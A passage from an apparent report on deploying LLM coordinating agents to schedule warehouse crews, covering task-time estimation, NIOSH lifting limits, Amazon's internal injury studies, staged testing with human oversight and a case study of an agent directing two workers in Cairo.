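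Models do better when they formulate the problem for a solver. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) finds that general-purpose models, working as agents with access to a solver's documentation, formulate classical scheduling problems reliably and often produce a working program on the first attempt. Problems that closely tie production to the movement of goods inside the plant remain difficult, and scheduling a warehouse shift has much in common with them. The paper also notes that practitioners have no correct answer to compare the result with, and recommends constraint checkers that don't depend on the solver.

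Some researchers have the agent write the solver itself. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* compares such programs with commercial products on standard problems. The commercial CP Optimizer did better on one family of problems, where processing takes much longer than transport. An employer who already owns a good solver has little reason to let an agent replace it.

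Köhle and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested AI agents on running equipment step by step. They had Gemma 4, an openly available model small enough for one workstation, run a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor. The factory put wooden blocks on plates, inspected them and sent them out. The researchers used nine challenges, with ten runs each, to compare three arrangements: one agent for everything, a coordinator with an agent for each module, and module agents that talk directly to each other. The coordinator arrangement succeeded in 87% of runs and each of the other two in 93%, and ordinary orders almost never failed.

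The three designs handled silent faults differently. When a belt segment reported success without moving the plate, the coordinator worked around the fault in all ten runs, the module agents in five and the single agent in four. When every block in one assembly module was defective, the order reversed. The single agent switched to the other module every time, while the coordinator succeeded in only two runs and otherwise alternated between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes before timing out. If the modules had been people, they would have spent those 17 minutes repeating the same useless job on instruction. A limit on repeated instructions would be a simple safeguard.

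None of these tests involved a crew. The schedules were not carried out, or the orders went to robots and simulated machines, which, unlike workers, don't get tired or leave at the end of a shift. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, reports high rates of correct commands in prototype production systems but lists two conditions: a precise digital representation of the plant, and human intervention when safety is at stake. Forty workers are harder to represent that precisely than a conveyor. Köhle and colleagues suggest a more cautious use of their own system, in which the agents work out a production sequence in simulation and an engineer approves it before it reaches the machines.

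## Judging how long a task takes, who can do it and at what pace

The assignment formula needs a time for every pairing of worker and task, and the solver doesn't correct for errors in the times it receives. Few sites have separate times for each worker. They usually have a standard time for each task, the time the employer expects a trained worker to need, with allowances for rest and delay. If the standards are too short, the agent will schedule trucks that the crew can't fill in time. If managers also use those standards as targets, the crew may have to work at a pace that injures people.

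### How employers make standard times

In a time study, an observer with a stopwatch times a worker over several cycles of a task. The observer also judges how fast the worker is going compared with a normal pace, which gives the rating. Then

standard time = observed time × rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a packer takes 20 minutes per load, and the observer thinks she is working a quarter faster than normal. The normal time is 20 × 1.25 = 25 minutes, and a 20% allowance for rest and small delays brings the standard to 30. If the observer had thought her pace normal, the standard would have been 24 minutes. A fifth of the 30-minute standard therefore comes from one person's judgement of her speed rather than from the stopwatch.

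Predetermined motion times remove the need for a rating. An analyst splits the task into elementary movements, such as reaching, and looks up a reference duration for each in a table. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) lists the main systems, including Methods-Time Measurement, Work-Factor and the Maynard Operation Sequence Technique. An analyst can use these tables to set a time for work at a packing bench before it is built, but still has to add allowances and describe the work correctly. If one carton in three needs a second strip of tape and the description omits it, the standard time will be too short.

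Many warehouses can also average the time between scans. This takes little work and is always current, but it measures how people work now, including their shortcuts. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for labour, describes Amazon workers who skip ladders and lift heavy items alone to keep up. One worker said the lifting technique in the company's safety videos can take two minutes, and no one has that much time. A standard based on these workers' scans would be based on the time the unsafe methods take.

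### What the times leave out

Congestion is hard to correct for because it depends on the plan. If an agent sends five pickers to one aisle, each might need 40 minutes for a list that takes 30 in an empty aisle. The solver's time estimates were right until the crew followed the plan and crowded the aisle. Capping the number of people per aisle is a crude fix, but it works with an ordinary solver.

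Damaged goods make task times less predictable. Most pallets unload on schedule, but one with crushed cartons and leaking detergent might take three times as long. An average that is right over a month can be badly wrong for a single trailer, so the planner needs a range as well as an average.

New workers get faster with practice. A common rule of thumb is that the time a task takes falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of repetitions doubles. With a 10% fall, somebody who needs 60 minutes the first time needs 54 the second time, about 49 the fourth and 44 the eighth. Fatigue slows people down over a shift. If the agent allows the same time for a task in the seventh hour as in the second, the crew will tend to fall behind just before the trucks leave, and the agent may then ask tired people to hurry.

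Setting standards from scan averages can also raise the pace without anyone choosing to raise it. Suppose the software sets each week's standard at last week's average and warns everyone who falls short. The slower workers speed up, which raises the average and so the next standard. To prevent this, the employer should freeze the standards between reviews and have a person approve each change.

### What language models know about durations

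An agent takes most of its task times from the warehouse system, along with any errors in them, but it may invent others. Suppose a leak soaks 300 cartons and somebody has to relabel them. This job has no standard time, but the solver requires a duration as input, so the language model supplies 45 minutes. In the plan, this guess looks just like a time that an engineer measured over fifty cycles.

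Researchers have published very little on how accurate such guesses are for physical work. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how workers in 876 US occupations divide their time. They first asked a language model how long one instance of each task takes. Combined with survey data on how often workers do each task, the answers added up to more than the working week. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 only which of two tasks takes longer. They ranked the tasks from its answers and used a solver to find durations that fitted the ranking, the frequencies and a seven-hour day.

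The resulting rankings agreed moderately well with those of workers. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, roughly the same as the agreement between individual workers and their own group. But the check covered only 10 or 11 people in each of five occupations, all of them office jobs, such as lawyer and secretary. A ranking also doesn't show how many minutes a task takes. A supervisor who already knows that unloading takes longer than packing still needs a time estimate to predict whether the trailer will be empty by eight.

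A warehouse may find the method more useful than the numbers. It knows how long yesterday's shift was and what the crew finished, so it can reject any set of task times that implies the crew couldn't have finished that work in that shift.

Giving the model examples from the site should help too. Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* that when language models predicted everyday human activities, one or two examples in the prompt improved the estimated durations. The prompts in *BRIDGE* (2026), which ask models how long experts need for benchmark tasks, include reference points for different levels of difficulty. For the soaked cartons, the prompt could include measured times for ordinary relabelling and for repacking.

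Language models are poor at estimating how long even their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that models overestimated the duration of their tasks by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. When descriptions of complexity were misleading, GPT-5 correctly chose the longer of two tasks only 18% of the time. Judging human work is a different problem, and the models' training data includes a great deal about it, but job descriptions can mislead in a warehouse too. A "quick top-up" of one high shelf might need a lift truck and a second person.

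An employer should treat every invented time as a guess until somebody tests these models on warehouse work. The agent should label each time with its source and a range, and a supervisor should confirm any guess before the plan depends on it. After the job, the site can replace the guess with the actual time.

### Three workers, one set of standards

Even an accurate standard time doesn't show how workers differ. Suppose a crew has to unload a trailer, pack a load and stow a delivery, with one worker on each task. The table gives the standard and true times in minutes.

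| | Unloading | Packing | Stowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Ben | 60 | 28 | 40 |
| Cho | 90 | 32 | 45 |

The six possible assignments differ a lot in reality, even though, according to the standards, each takes 120 minutes of work and the last person finishes after 50 minutes.

| Unloading | Packing | Stowing | Total work | Last finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
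| Ana | Cho | Ben | 112 | 40 |
| Ana | Ben | Cho | 113 | 45 |
| Ben | Cho | Ana | 127 | 60 |
| Ben | Ana | Cho | 135 | 60 |
| Cho | Ben | Ana | 153 | 90 |
| Cho | Ana | Ben | 160 | 90 |

The worst assignment takes 48 more minutes of work than the best, and the last person finishes 50 minutes later. The solver doesn't account for this difference and scores all six plans equally, so it returns whichever it finds first, which could be the same bad plan every evening. A supervisor who knew the crew would keep Cho away from the trailer. Amazon managers have complained that their software ignores such differences between workers.

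The standard for unloading fits Ana and Ben's average of 50 minutes, but it assumes a trained worker with no particular limitations, and Cho might not be one. The data record that she takes 90 minutes, but not why. She may never have been trained to unload, which the employer can fix, or she may be recovering from an injury, which more practice could make worse.

### Correcting the error without timing everyone

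If the employer recorded a time for every worker and task, the solver would return the 112-minute plan. But keeping these times up to date would require tracking everybody constantly, and a manager could later use the same records to decide whom to discipline.

The file could also lead to discrimination even if it contained nothing about age, sex or disability. A worker with a bad shoulder will probably unload slowly, and so may some older workers. If dock work pays a bonus or leads to promotion, an agent that assigns it to the fastest unloaders will exclude many of these people based only on their unloading times. Ana is at risk too, because the strain of unloading every evening would not appear in the data until she reported an injury. The law also restricts which worker data an employer may use to allocate tasks.

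The table compares some alternatives, using the same three workers.

| What the planner knows | Possible total | Last finish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard times only | 112 to 160 | 40 to 90 | Treats all workers as the same |
| Crew averages: 63, 30 and 40 minutes | 112 to 160 | 40 to 90 | Better forecast, no better assignment |
| Certified skills: only Ana and Ben may unload | 112 to 135 | 40 to 60 | A badly designed test can exclude people unfairly |
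| Declared limits: Cho opts out of unloading | 112 to 135 | 40 to 60 | Workers must feel safe declaring them |
| Individual times | 112 | 40 | Surveillance and discrimination |

Using crew averages raises the forecast from 120 minutes to 133, which is the true average of the six plans. A manager can see from this that the evening needs more people or a later truck. But in a crew of three, somebody could easily work out who is slow, so averaging over a whole shift or several weeks is better.

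Certified skills are enough to rule out the two worst plans, without data on how long individual workers take. The employer can also use the certifications to see whom to train. The certification test should check whether a worker can do the task safely, because a speed test would bring back the problems of timing individuals.

A declared limit works the same way when the reason is a sore shoulder. The agent only needs to be told that Cho isn't unloading today, and she can keep the diagnosis private. But if declaring a limit means she gets fewer hours, she will probably keep quiet and unload the trailer.

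A more thorough method compares what a task demands with what a person can do. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* uses IMBA, a German system for assessing people's capabilities, particularly those of people with disabilities. Such a comparison could show that Cho can unload with a lifting aid, whereas a simple certificate would exclude her. But a full capability profile contains much more sensitive information than a list of times.

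Forecasting with crew averages and assigning people by certificates and declared limits is probably sensible for most sites. In the example, the worst remaining plan takes 23 minutes longer than the best, and the supervisor can recover much of that time by using what she knows about the crew. A delay of that size is worth accepting to avoid keeping a speed record on everyone.

### Checking whether a lifting pace is too hard

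A standard time can be accurate and still describe work that damages people's backs. For lifting, a planner can use the revised lifting equation of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In its manual, NIOSH (2021) starts from a load of 23 kg, the limit for an ideal lift, and reduces it with six multipliers that are each at most 1:

recommended weight limit = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × CM × FM

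The result is the weight that nearly all healthy workers could lift over a substantial period, such as eight hours, without an increased risk of back pain from lifting. Dividing the actual load by this limit gives the lifting index. If the index is above 1, the task probably raises the risk for some workers.

Suppose a worker moves 10 kg cartons from a low pallet to a conveyor for a full eight-hour shift. Her hands start 30 cm above the floor and 40 cm in front of her ankles, with a fair grip on the carton. Each carton starts 45 degrees to one side of her, and she raises it 70 cm.

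| Part of the lift | NIOSH's rule | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance H = 40 cm | HM = 25 / H | 0.625 |
| Start height V = 30 cm | VM = 1 − 0.003 × (75 − V), for heights below 75 cm | 0.865 |
| Vertical travel D = 70 cm | DM = 0.82 + 4.5 / D | 0.884 |
| Twist A = 45 degrees | AM = 1 − 0.0032 × A | 0.856 |
| Fair grip, start below 75 cm | CM from a table | 0.95 |
| 4 lifts a minute, 2 to 8 hours | FM from a table | 0.45 |
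| 6 lifts a minute, 2 to 8 hours | FM from a table | 0.27 |

At four lifts a minute, the recommended limit is 4.0 kg, so the lifting index is 10 / 4.0, or about 2.5. At six lifts a minute, the limit drops to 2.4 kg and the index rises to 4.1. Working 50% faster therefore raises the index by two thirds. An agent that releases cartons faster to clear a backlog could cause this change without giving any instruction about lifting.

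Slowing down isn't enough to make this task acceptable, because the index would still be 1.3 at one lift every five minutes. Changing the workstation helps much more. If the employer puts the pallet on a lift table so that the hands start at 75 cm, and turns it so nobody has to twist, the index at four lifts a minute falls to about 1.5. With the low pallet, the worker would have to slow to one lift a minute to reach the same index. An agent that can only change the pace and the assignments can't make these changes, so it should report high indices to somebody who can move the pallet.

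The index is only a rough guide. A value of 4.1 doesn't mean four times the risk, because nobody knows how quickly risk rises with the index. NIOSH also says that the equation has not been fully validated. The equation covers two-handed lifts by healthy workers in moderate temperatures, with little carrying. It doesn't apply in restricted spaces or to shifts with more than eight hours of lifting, which rules out a hot, narrow trailer and many of the 10- to 12-hour shifts at Amazon. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, the agent should pass it to an ergonomist instead of calculating an index.

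An agent would often lack the inputs too. A warehouse system may record the carton's weight and the number of scans per minute, but it rarely records where the worker's hands are. In *Vision-Language Models for Ergonomic Assessment of Manual Lifting Tasks* (2026), Rajabi, Ojelade and colleagues estimated hand positions from video. Their best system used text prompts to find the worker, the hands and the box, traced their outlines, and then estimated the distances with a trained model. With several cameras, its average error was about 6 to 8 cm horizontally and 5 to 8 cm vertically.

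In the carton example, at four lifts a minute, a horizontal error of 7 cm would put the index anywhere between about 2.1 and 2.9. This is accurate enough to identify a bad lift, but not to tell whether a task is just above or just below 1. The test was also fairly easy, because 32 healthy young adults lifted boxes straight in front of them in a laboratory. *Vision-Language Models for Occupational Physical Exposure Assessment* (2026) applies a similar approach to the forces on workers' hands. An employer who tries such a system could film a volunteer doing each task once instead of filming the whole crew all day.

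### What Amazon's own studies found about speed

The most detailed public evidence on pace and injuries comes from Amazon and concerns rate targets, tracking software and robots. Comparable injury data for crews directed by a language-model agent do not seem to exist yet.

The Senate HELP Committee's staff interviewed 135 people over 18 months, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. The people interviewed had mostly come forward with complaints, so their accounts can't show how common injuries are. The committee also analyzed injury records, which are better evidence of that, and found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The report's descriptions of two internal Amazon projects are its most useful parts for somebody setting up an agent.

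Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen by 40% in the first months of the pandemic. The team examined 42 variables, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted were among the variables most strongly correlated with injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. The team estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15% less likely.

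The team proposed keeping two pandemic policies, which had paused discipline for slow work and given workers more time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for recommendations that would not reduce productivity. The team then looked for the highest pick rate that would keep injuries at their current level, and found that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour. But this required full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more written warnings, which the team had just linked to injuries. A company that gives an agent this objective accepts the current injury rate as its limit, and the agent will use any improvement in safety to raise the pace of work.

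In 2022, the team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic container reached a worker. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI disputed that speed causes injuries and found lower injury rates among faster workers. It suggested that slower workers might have greater "frailty", meaning an intrinsic likelihood of injury. Amazon then cancelled the planned trial of the pauses.

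Core AI didn't have data that followed individuals over time, so it couldn't tell whether slow workers got hurt because of their pace or had slowed down because they were already hurt. One worker told the committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and managed 55 after a shoulder injury. Core AI acknowledged this problem, and it also lacked data on the rates managers expected. An agent with the same data might conclude that fast workers are safe and give them more work.

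Soteria's findings have a similar weakness. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and report the injury afterwards, in which case the warning didn't cause the injury. The pandemic also changed many things besides discipline. An Amazon economist testified that Soteria had failed to control for confounding factors. A trial of the pauses at randomly chosen sites would have been much better evidence than either team's correlations.

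Around 2021, Project Elderwand tried to limit how many picks workers made per shift in warehouses with robots. It estimated that the risk to the lower back became too high at around 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Workers averaged 2,398 per shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The team wanted software to enforce the limit by withholding new tasks from anyone who worked faster, until they took a break.

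The team expected the limit to reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1%, which may be too optimistic. The estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks, since going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%. But the team also found that each additional 100 picks raised the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If that is a relative increase, the cut would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The case for a limit doesn't depend on this estimate, but an employer should not expect injuries to fall by a fifth.

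Amazon approved a preliminary test that was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and then rejected the limit. It told the committee that, for technical reasons, the software could not enforce the limit. A coordinating agent could overcome that obstacle fairly easily, because it assigns the picks and can count them. The rule checker could then reject any plan that takes a worker above the limit.

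Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it called the report's premise "fundamentally flawed" and the Soteria paper "analytically unsound". It says that comparing itself with similar employers is the most effective way to know where it stands. It also called the Elderwand intervention "ineffective", according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that Amazon accused the committee's chair, Bernie Sanders, of misleading the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, dismissed the report as partisan.

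Washington State cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe work in its warehouses, but the agency that heard the appeal overturned the citations. When the committee published its report, the state planned to appeal. The committee's case against Amazon has gaps because it never obtained the data behind either team's analysis, although it blames Amazon for withholding documents.

### Robots and the faster pace around them

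Research from outside Amazon suggests that automation can change the kind of injury workers get. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Centres with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, those that cause people to miss work, but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase in non-severe injuries was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

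The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some mentioned pick rates two to three times as high as at other sites. This fits the injury figures, because the robots take over the long walks and heavy lifts while the workers repeat the remaining movement faster. But the study didn't randomly assign robots to warehouses, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the result.

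Simpler comparisons give a different result for severe injuries. Engadget reports that the Center for Investigative Reporting found serious injuries were 50% more frequent at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a 2019 rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% above the rate at other sites. These are raw comparisons, and the warehouses with robots may differ in what they ship and how busy they are. The estimates by Burtch and his colleagues are probably more reliable, but the disagreement is large enough to leave the 40% reduction uncertain.

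A coordinating agent could have a similar effect without any robots, because eliminating waiting and unnecessary walking would also eliminate pauses in which people recover. This is an inference from the robot study. An employer can check it by counting sprains and light-duty cases as well as lost workdays, since lost workdays alone would have made the robots look like a clear success.

### Rotating workers by algorithm

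In April 2021, Jeff Bezos proposed reducing repetitive strain with "sophisticated algorithms" that would rotate workers between jobs using different muscle groups (DeGeurin, 2021, *Bezos’s call for automated staffing schedules to reduce injuries*). According to DeGeurin, Bezos claimed that in early studies these schedules had reduced musculoskeletal disorders by 32% and halved the time employees spent away from work. It is doubtful that the schedules caused these improvements, because injuries had already fallen sharply across Amazon in 2020, when the company relaxed its pace rules.

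In Project Soteria, Amazon tested job rotation at one Washington warehouse between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift in another position, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%, according to documents that the Senate HELP Committee obtained. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but had risen above 300 by the end of the test. The results are promising, but they come from one site over about three months, and the committee mentions no comparison group. Amazon considered extending the test to eight more sites in 2022. It has said publicly that it introduced some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

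Under the lifting equation, rotation could reduce strain if workers alternate lifting with light work. In the carton example, six lifts a minute over a full shift gave an index of 4.1. If the worker lifts for no more than an hour and then does light work for at least as long, the frequency multiplier rises from 0.27 to 0.75 and the index falls to 1.5. NIOSH's examples of light work include monitoring operations and light assembly. Moving somebody from unloading to stowing would not count as a change to light work if both involve steady lifting. An agent should track each person's lifting across all jobs, because jobs with different titles can involve the same strain.

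Rotation also takes more time, so a solver won't schedule it unless required to. If Ana and Ben take turns at unloading while Cho packs, the crew needs 112 minutes of work on one evening and 127 on the next. In the Washington test, the pick rate was down by 13% in the first weeks but later recovered, and managers who judged the test by those weeks might have stopped it too soon. So the employer should set the maximum lifting time as a hard limit and keep rotation going for at least a few months before judging its effect on output.

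## Testing an agent before it directs a crew

An employer can introduce a coordinating agent in four stages. The agent replays past shifts, then runs silently beside the human planner, then advises the supervisor, and finally directs one area of the building. The employer should find as many errors as possible in the early stages, because a mistake in a replay harms no one, while a mistake on the floor can make a worker miss a break or injure their back. The trials described below did not compare this sequence with other ways of starting, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The employer should write down the stopping conditions before each stage begins, because a manager who has put three months into a trial will usually find a reason to continue.

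### Replaying past shifts

In a replay, the agent receives the records of a finished shift moment by moment and has to plan as if the shift were live. At 5:10 it gets what the warehouse system contained at 5:10 and nothing later. People correct records afterwards, so the replay has to go by when each entry was made. If a supervisor entered a sick call at 7:00 and backdated it to 4:00, a replay that used the backdated time would give the agent the news three hours early. The replayed shifts should include ordinary ones as well as ones with breakdowns and absent workers.

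A replay can reveal whether the agent makes plans that break hard limits, misreads data, translates goals wrongly from the language model to the solver, or answers too late to be useful. The tester can also deliberately damage the data, for example by removing the attendance feed or setting a clock wrong, and check whether the agent raises an alarm.

A replay can't show how the evening would have gone under the agent's plan. Suppose the agent moves Ana to packing at 5:10, but the supervisor actually left her in picking. All the records after 5:10 reflect the supervisor's decision. To continue from the agent's decision, the employer needs a simulator that estimates the new queues, and the result depends partly on that simulator. A more modest method is to judge each decision separately and return the agent to the recorded situation before the next one.

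The tester should stop and repair the system if a plan that breaks a hard limit gets past the rule checker, because no other check would keep that plan from reaching the crew. Even if *n* independent replays produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After thirty shifts without a violation, the rate could still be one shift in ten, and it takes about three hundred to lower that bound to one in a hundred.

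The agent should also have to beat both what the supervisor actually did and a fixed plan that software computes at the start of the shift.

### Why more managing can do worse

Results from MA-Gym (short for Manager Agent Gym) suggest that a plan made once is a strong baseline. Masters and colleagues released the simulator in October 2025 with their game model of management. It contains 20 workflows, such as launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence or negotiating a contract. The manager agent gets a set of tasks, some of which have to wait for others, and a team of AI workers and simulated humans. Workers join or leave partway through, and in many workflows the simulated client changes priorities.

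The researchers compared three AI managers, all using GPT-5. The first reasoned about the situation and chose one action at a time, such as assigning a task, splitting it up or messaging a worker. The second read the whole workflow at the start, assigned every task to the most suitable worker and did nothing more. The third, a baseline, had to take actions of randomly chosen types. Each manager ran every workflow five times, with at most 100 management actions per run.

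| How GPT-5 managed | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random types of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The goal completion score is based on a list of 10 to 25 deliverables for each workflow, and more important deliverables earn more points. A language model usually judges whether the team produced them. The constraint score falls with each soft constraint the team breaks. If the team breaks any hard constraint, the constraint score is 0 and the run ends.

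The step-by-step manager did worse on goals mainly because work waited for it. It could take only one action per time step, so tasks that were ready to start often had to wait for it to assign them. Using actions to look things up made the waits longer. In one published run, on a bank's capital report, four of the first 30 actions only checked which workers were free. The manager also split tasks and added dependencies between them, which created more points where one slow worker could delay all the tasks that followed. Masters and colleagues attribute the delays to such bottlenecks, particularly where human tasks blocked later ones. Runs took 46.9 simulated hours on average. Assigning everything at the start reduced the time in 16 of the 20 workflows, by 83 hours for a marketing campaign.

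The step-by-step manager got 80% of its tasks finished but had a goal score of only 0.313, presumably because many of the finished tasks contributed little to the deliverables. A warehouse agent could likewise have its crew complete many moves and still send out a half-empty truck.

The manager that assigned everything at the start had a constraint score only slightly above that of random management. It trailed the step-by-step manager by more in workflows with many documents and audits, where it scored 0.419 and the step-by-step manager scored 0.579. This is plausible, because somebody has to notice when a sign-off is missing. On a shift, a rule checker can do much of that checking. A sensible design to test would therefore plan the whole shift at the start, check every plan against the hard limits, and replan only when something has clearly changed.

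Stronger models may not solve the constraint problem by themselves. Masters and colleagues repeated the step-by-step runs with the older GPT-4.1. It split 15 tasks, compared with 217 for GPT-5, and sent more than twice as many messages. GPT-5 achieved more of the goals, but the two models did about equally well on constraints. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher, so the contrast between the management styles is more useful than the scores.

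The scores are rough. The random manager completed none of its tasks and still scored 0.135 for goals, so the judges seem to have given some credit for unfinished work. Nearly all the workflows are office projects, and even the one on supply chains ends in a report. The simulated workers did not get tired or have to walk between aisles.

### Running silently beside the human planner

After the replays, the agent gets live data and plans every shift, but its plans aren't sent to the crew. Its account should have read-only access so that it can't send an instruction by accident. The human planner shouldn't see the agent's plans either, because the planner's own plans would then no longer be an independent comparison.

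Testing on live data reveals problems that don't show up in a tidy archive, such as late scans, an attendance feed that fails on Sundays, or an agent that takes six minutes to answer a question the supervisor settles in two. The cases where the agent and the supervisor disagree are even more useful. After the shift, she can look at a sample of these plans in unlabelled pairs, one hers and one the agent's, and explain which she prefers. Her reason will often be something the agent had no way of finding out, for example that door 4 sticks when it rains. Somebody should write these reasons down so they can serve as handover notes for the agent.

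An agent's plan can match the planner's and still be bad, since the agent and the planner may both send too many people to picking. Running the agent silently while a supervisor makes the real decisions also makes it look better than it is. If the agent's plan leaves packing one person short, the supervisor's decision has filled the gap by the next update, so the agent never has to work with the results of its own mistakes.

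The trial should stop if the agent keeps planning on old data without reporting a problem. If unrecorded facts explain a large share of the disagreements about a type of decision, the supervisor should keep making those decisions, at least until the records improve. A quiet fortnight is too short for this stage, which should include a peak week and a handover between at least two supervisors.

### Advice only

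Once the supervisor sees the agent's suggestions, they begin to influence the work, and the site can measure whether they help. The fair way to do this is to pick at random the shifts on which she sees them. The Peruvian agency did something similar when it showed suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases. Comparing accepted suggestions with rejected ones would be misleading, because a supervisor might accept more of them on easy shifts.

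A high acceptance rate does not prove that the agent is ready to act alone. Suppose it makes 60 suggestions in a shift and the supervisor accepts 54, or 90%. Acting alone, the agent would have sent the crew six instructions that she thought were wrong. She may also have accepted some of the 54 out of habit. The system should record how long she looks at each suggestion, since nobody can assess a move of three people in one second.

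Reasons to stop the test include a supervisor approving suggestions too quickly to have read them, suggestions that take more of the supervisor's time than they save, and suggestions that keep moving the same few workers. This stage can't show how workers would respond to the agent, because they still get their instructions from a person they know, who can explain the reason and see if they wince.

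### Limited authority in one area

In the last stage, the agent directs one area, for one kind of decision and a fixed number of weeks, with a supervisor present who can take over. It might start by setting the order of packing tasks and reporting afterwards, and later move people between packing stations unless the supervisor vetoes the move. The employer learns how the crew reacts to the agent's instructions, and whether many small moves that are each sensible make the shift miserable when combined. The employer should also switch the agent off once in the middle of a shift, after warning the supervisor, to see whether the crew can carry on without it.

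A three-month trial with forty workers is too small to show whether the agent injures people. At the rate OnLabor cites for Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, the trial would see about 0.8 serious injuries. Even if the agent doubled the risk, nobody could distinguish the result from chance. The site therefore has to watch earlier signs, such as late breaks, the lifting index and reports of soreness.

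The trial should stop at once if an instruction contributes to an injury, if a worker loses a rest period, or if the agent fails and nobody takes over within a few minutes. The agent should then go back to replays, with the failure added to the test set. A new version of the language model should also go through replays, because it may make different mistakes.

### Two workers in Cairo

One agent has directed paid workers under fairly similar conditions and left a detailed record. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes how GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, managed two people in Cairo for five shifts between 1 and 7 October 2026. The agent had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible from components and deliver them to a client by 17:00 on the last day. Wages came from a separate budget. The agent sent messages and numbered spending requests through a chat bot, and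 the workers paid only for what a request covered. They were not allowed to do any wiring, so a technician had to join the light to its cable.

The agent produced two lamps. The first was working by Monday, the third shift. A technician next door to the parts shop had wired its light for 50 pounds, and it stood on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop had offered five stands, but the agent bought one and never went back for the rest, which it needed to make more lamps. Six more lights were wired, but the only other stand was a card one that the agent and a worker designed. The second lamp was ready at 15:45 on the last day.

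The record makes it possible to separate the causes.

| Where the trouble came from | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent | Bought one stand out of five and turned down card that could have made more; sent six sets of parts to a technician 75 minutes away, a day after the first lamp worked; gave no departure time for the delivery |
| The workers | Made about 0.45 and 0.76 mistakes per hour, such as misreading an instruction or changing route without saying so; often left spending requests open |
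| Shops, technicians and traffic | The shop lacked the item, had the wrong kind or had too few in 12 of 19 first requests; wiring came late in 3 of 5 cases; 4 of 6 long rides overran |
| Tools and the model provider | The email tool showed only the sender and subject of four suppliers' replies; eight of ten phone calls never connected; the provider ran out of capacity on the last afternoon |

Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the agent's decisions limited the result more than the setbacks it faced. The prices support this conclusion, since the four remaining stands would have cost 720 pounds, less than the 865 pounds that the rides for the distant wiring job cost. The workers reported paying only 3,045 pounds in total, about two thirds of it for transport. The agent seems to have judged a stand expensive compared with a lamp's other parts, when it should have compared the price with the unspent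 budget.

The workers made about 23 mistakes over the five shifts, and most of them probably wasted a few minutes each. The open spending requests did more harm. The system reserved the money for each request until a worker reported paying or cancelling. By the last afternoon, 17 of 33 requests were still open, the system showed the agent as having only about 100 pounds left, and more than a quarter of the agent's messages between 13:00 and 16:00 were about bookkeeping. This problem is harder to blame on one party, because the workers forgot to close the requests, but the system's design made it easy to forget and kept money tied up when they did. Warehouses have the same weakness wherever a task stays open until a busy person confirms it.

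At 16:07 the agent stopped responding because the model provider had run out of capacity. It had not told the workers when to leave for the client's address, and at 16:25 one of them proposed going without further instructions. The crew could have managed either failure alone. A crew needs to have the rest of the plan, including any fixed times, before its agent stops responding. The supervisor should have a current copy that doesn't depend on the agent's servers.

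Ahmed and Khalil also took precautions that a site could copy. The workers knew beforehand that an AI model would direct them, and had instructions to refuse anything illegal, unethical or risky to their health. Either of them could stop the whole project with a command that the agent couldn't see.

### Simulating the Cairo shifts

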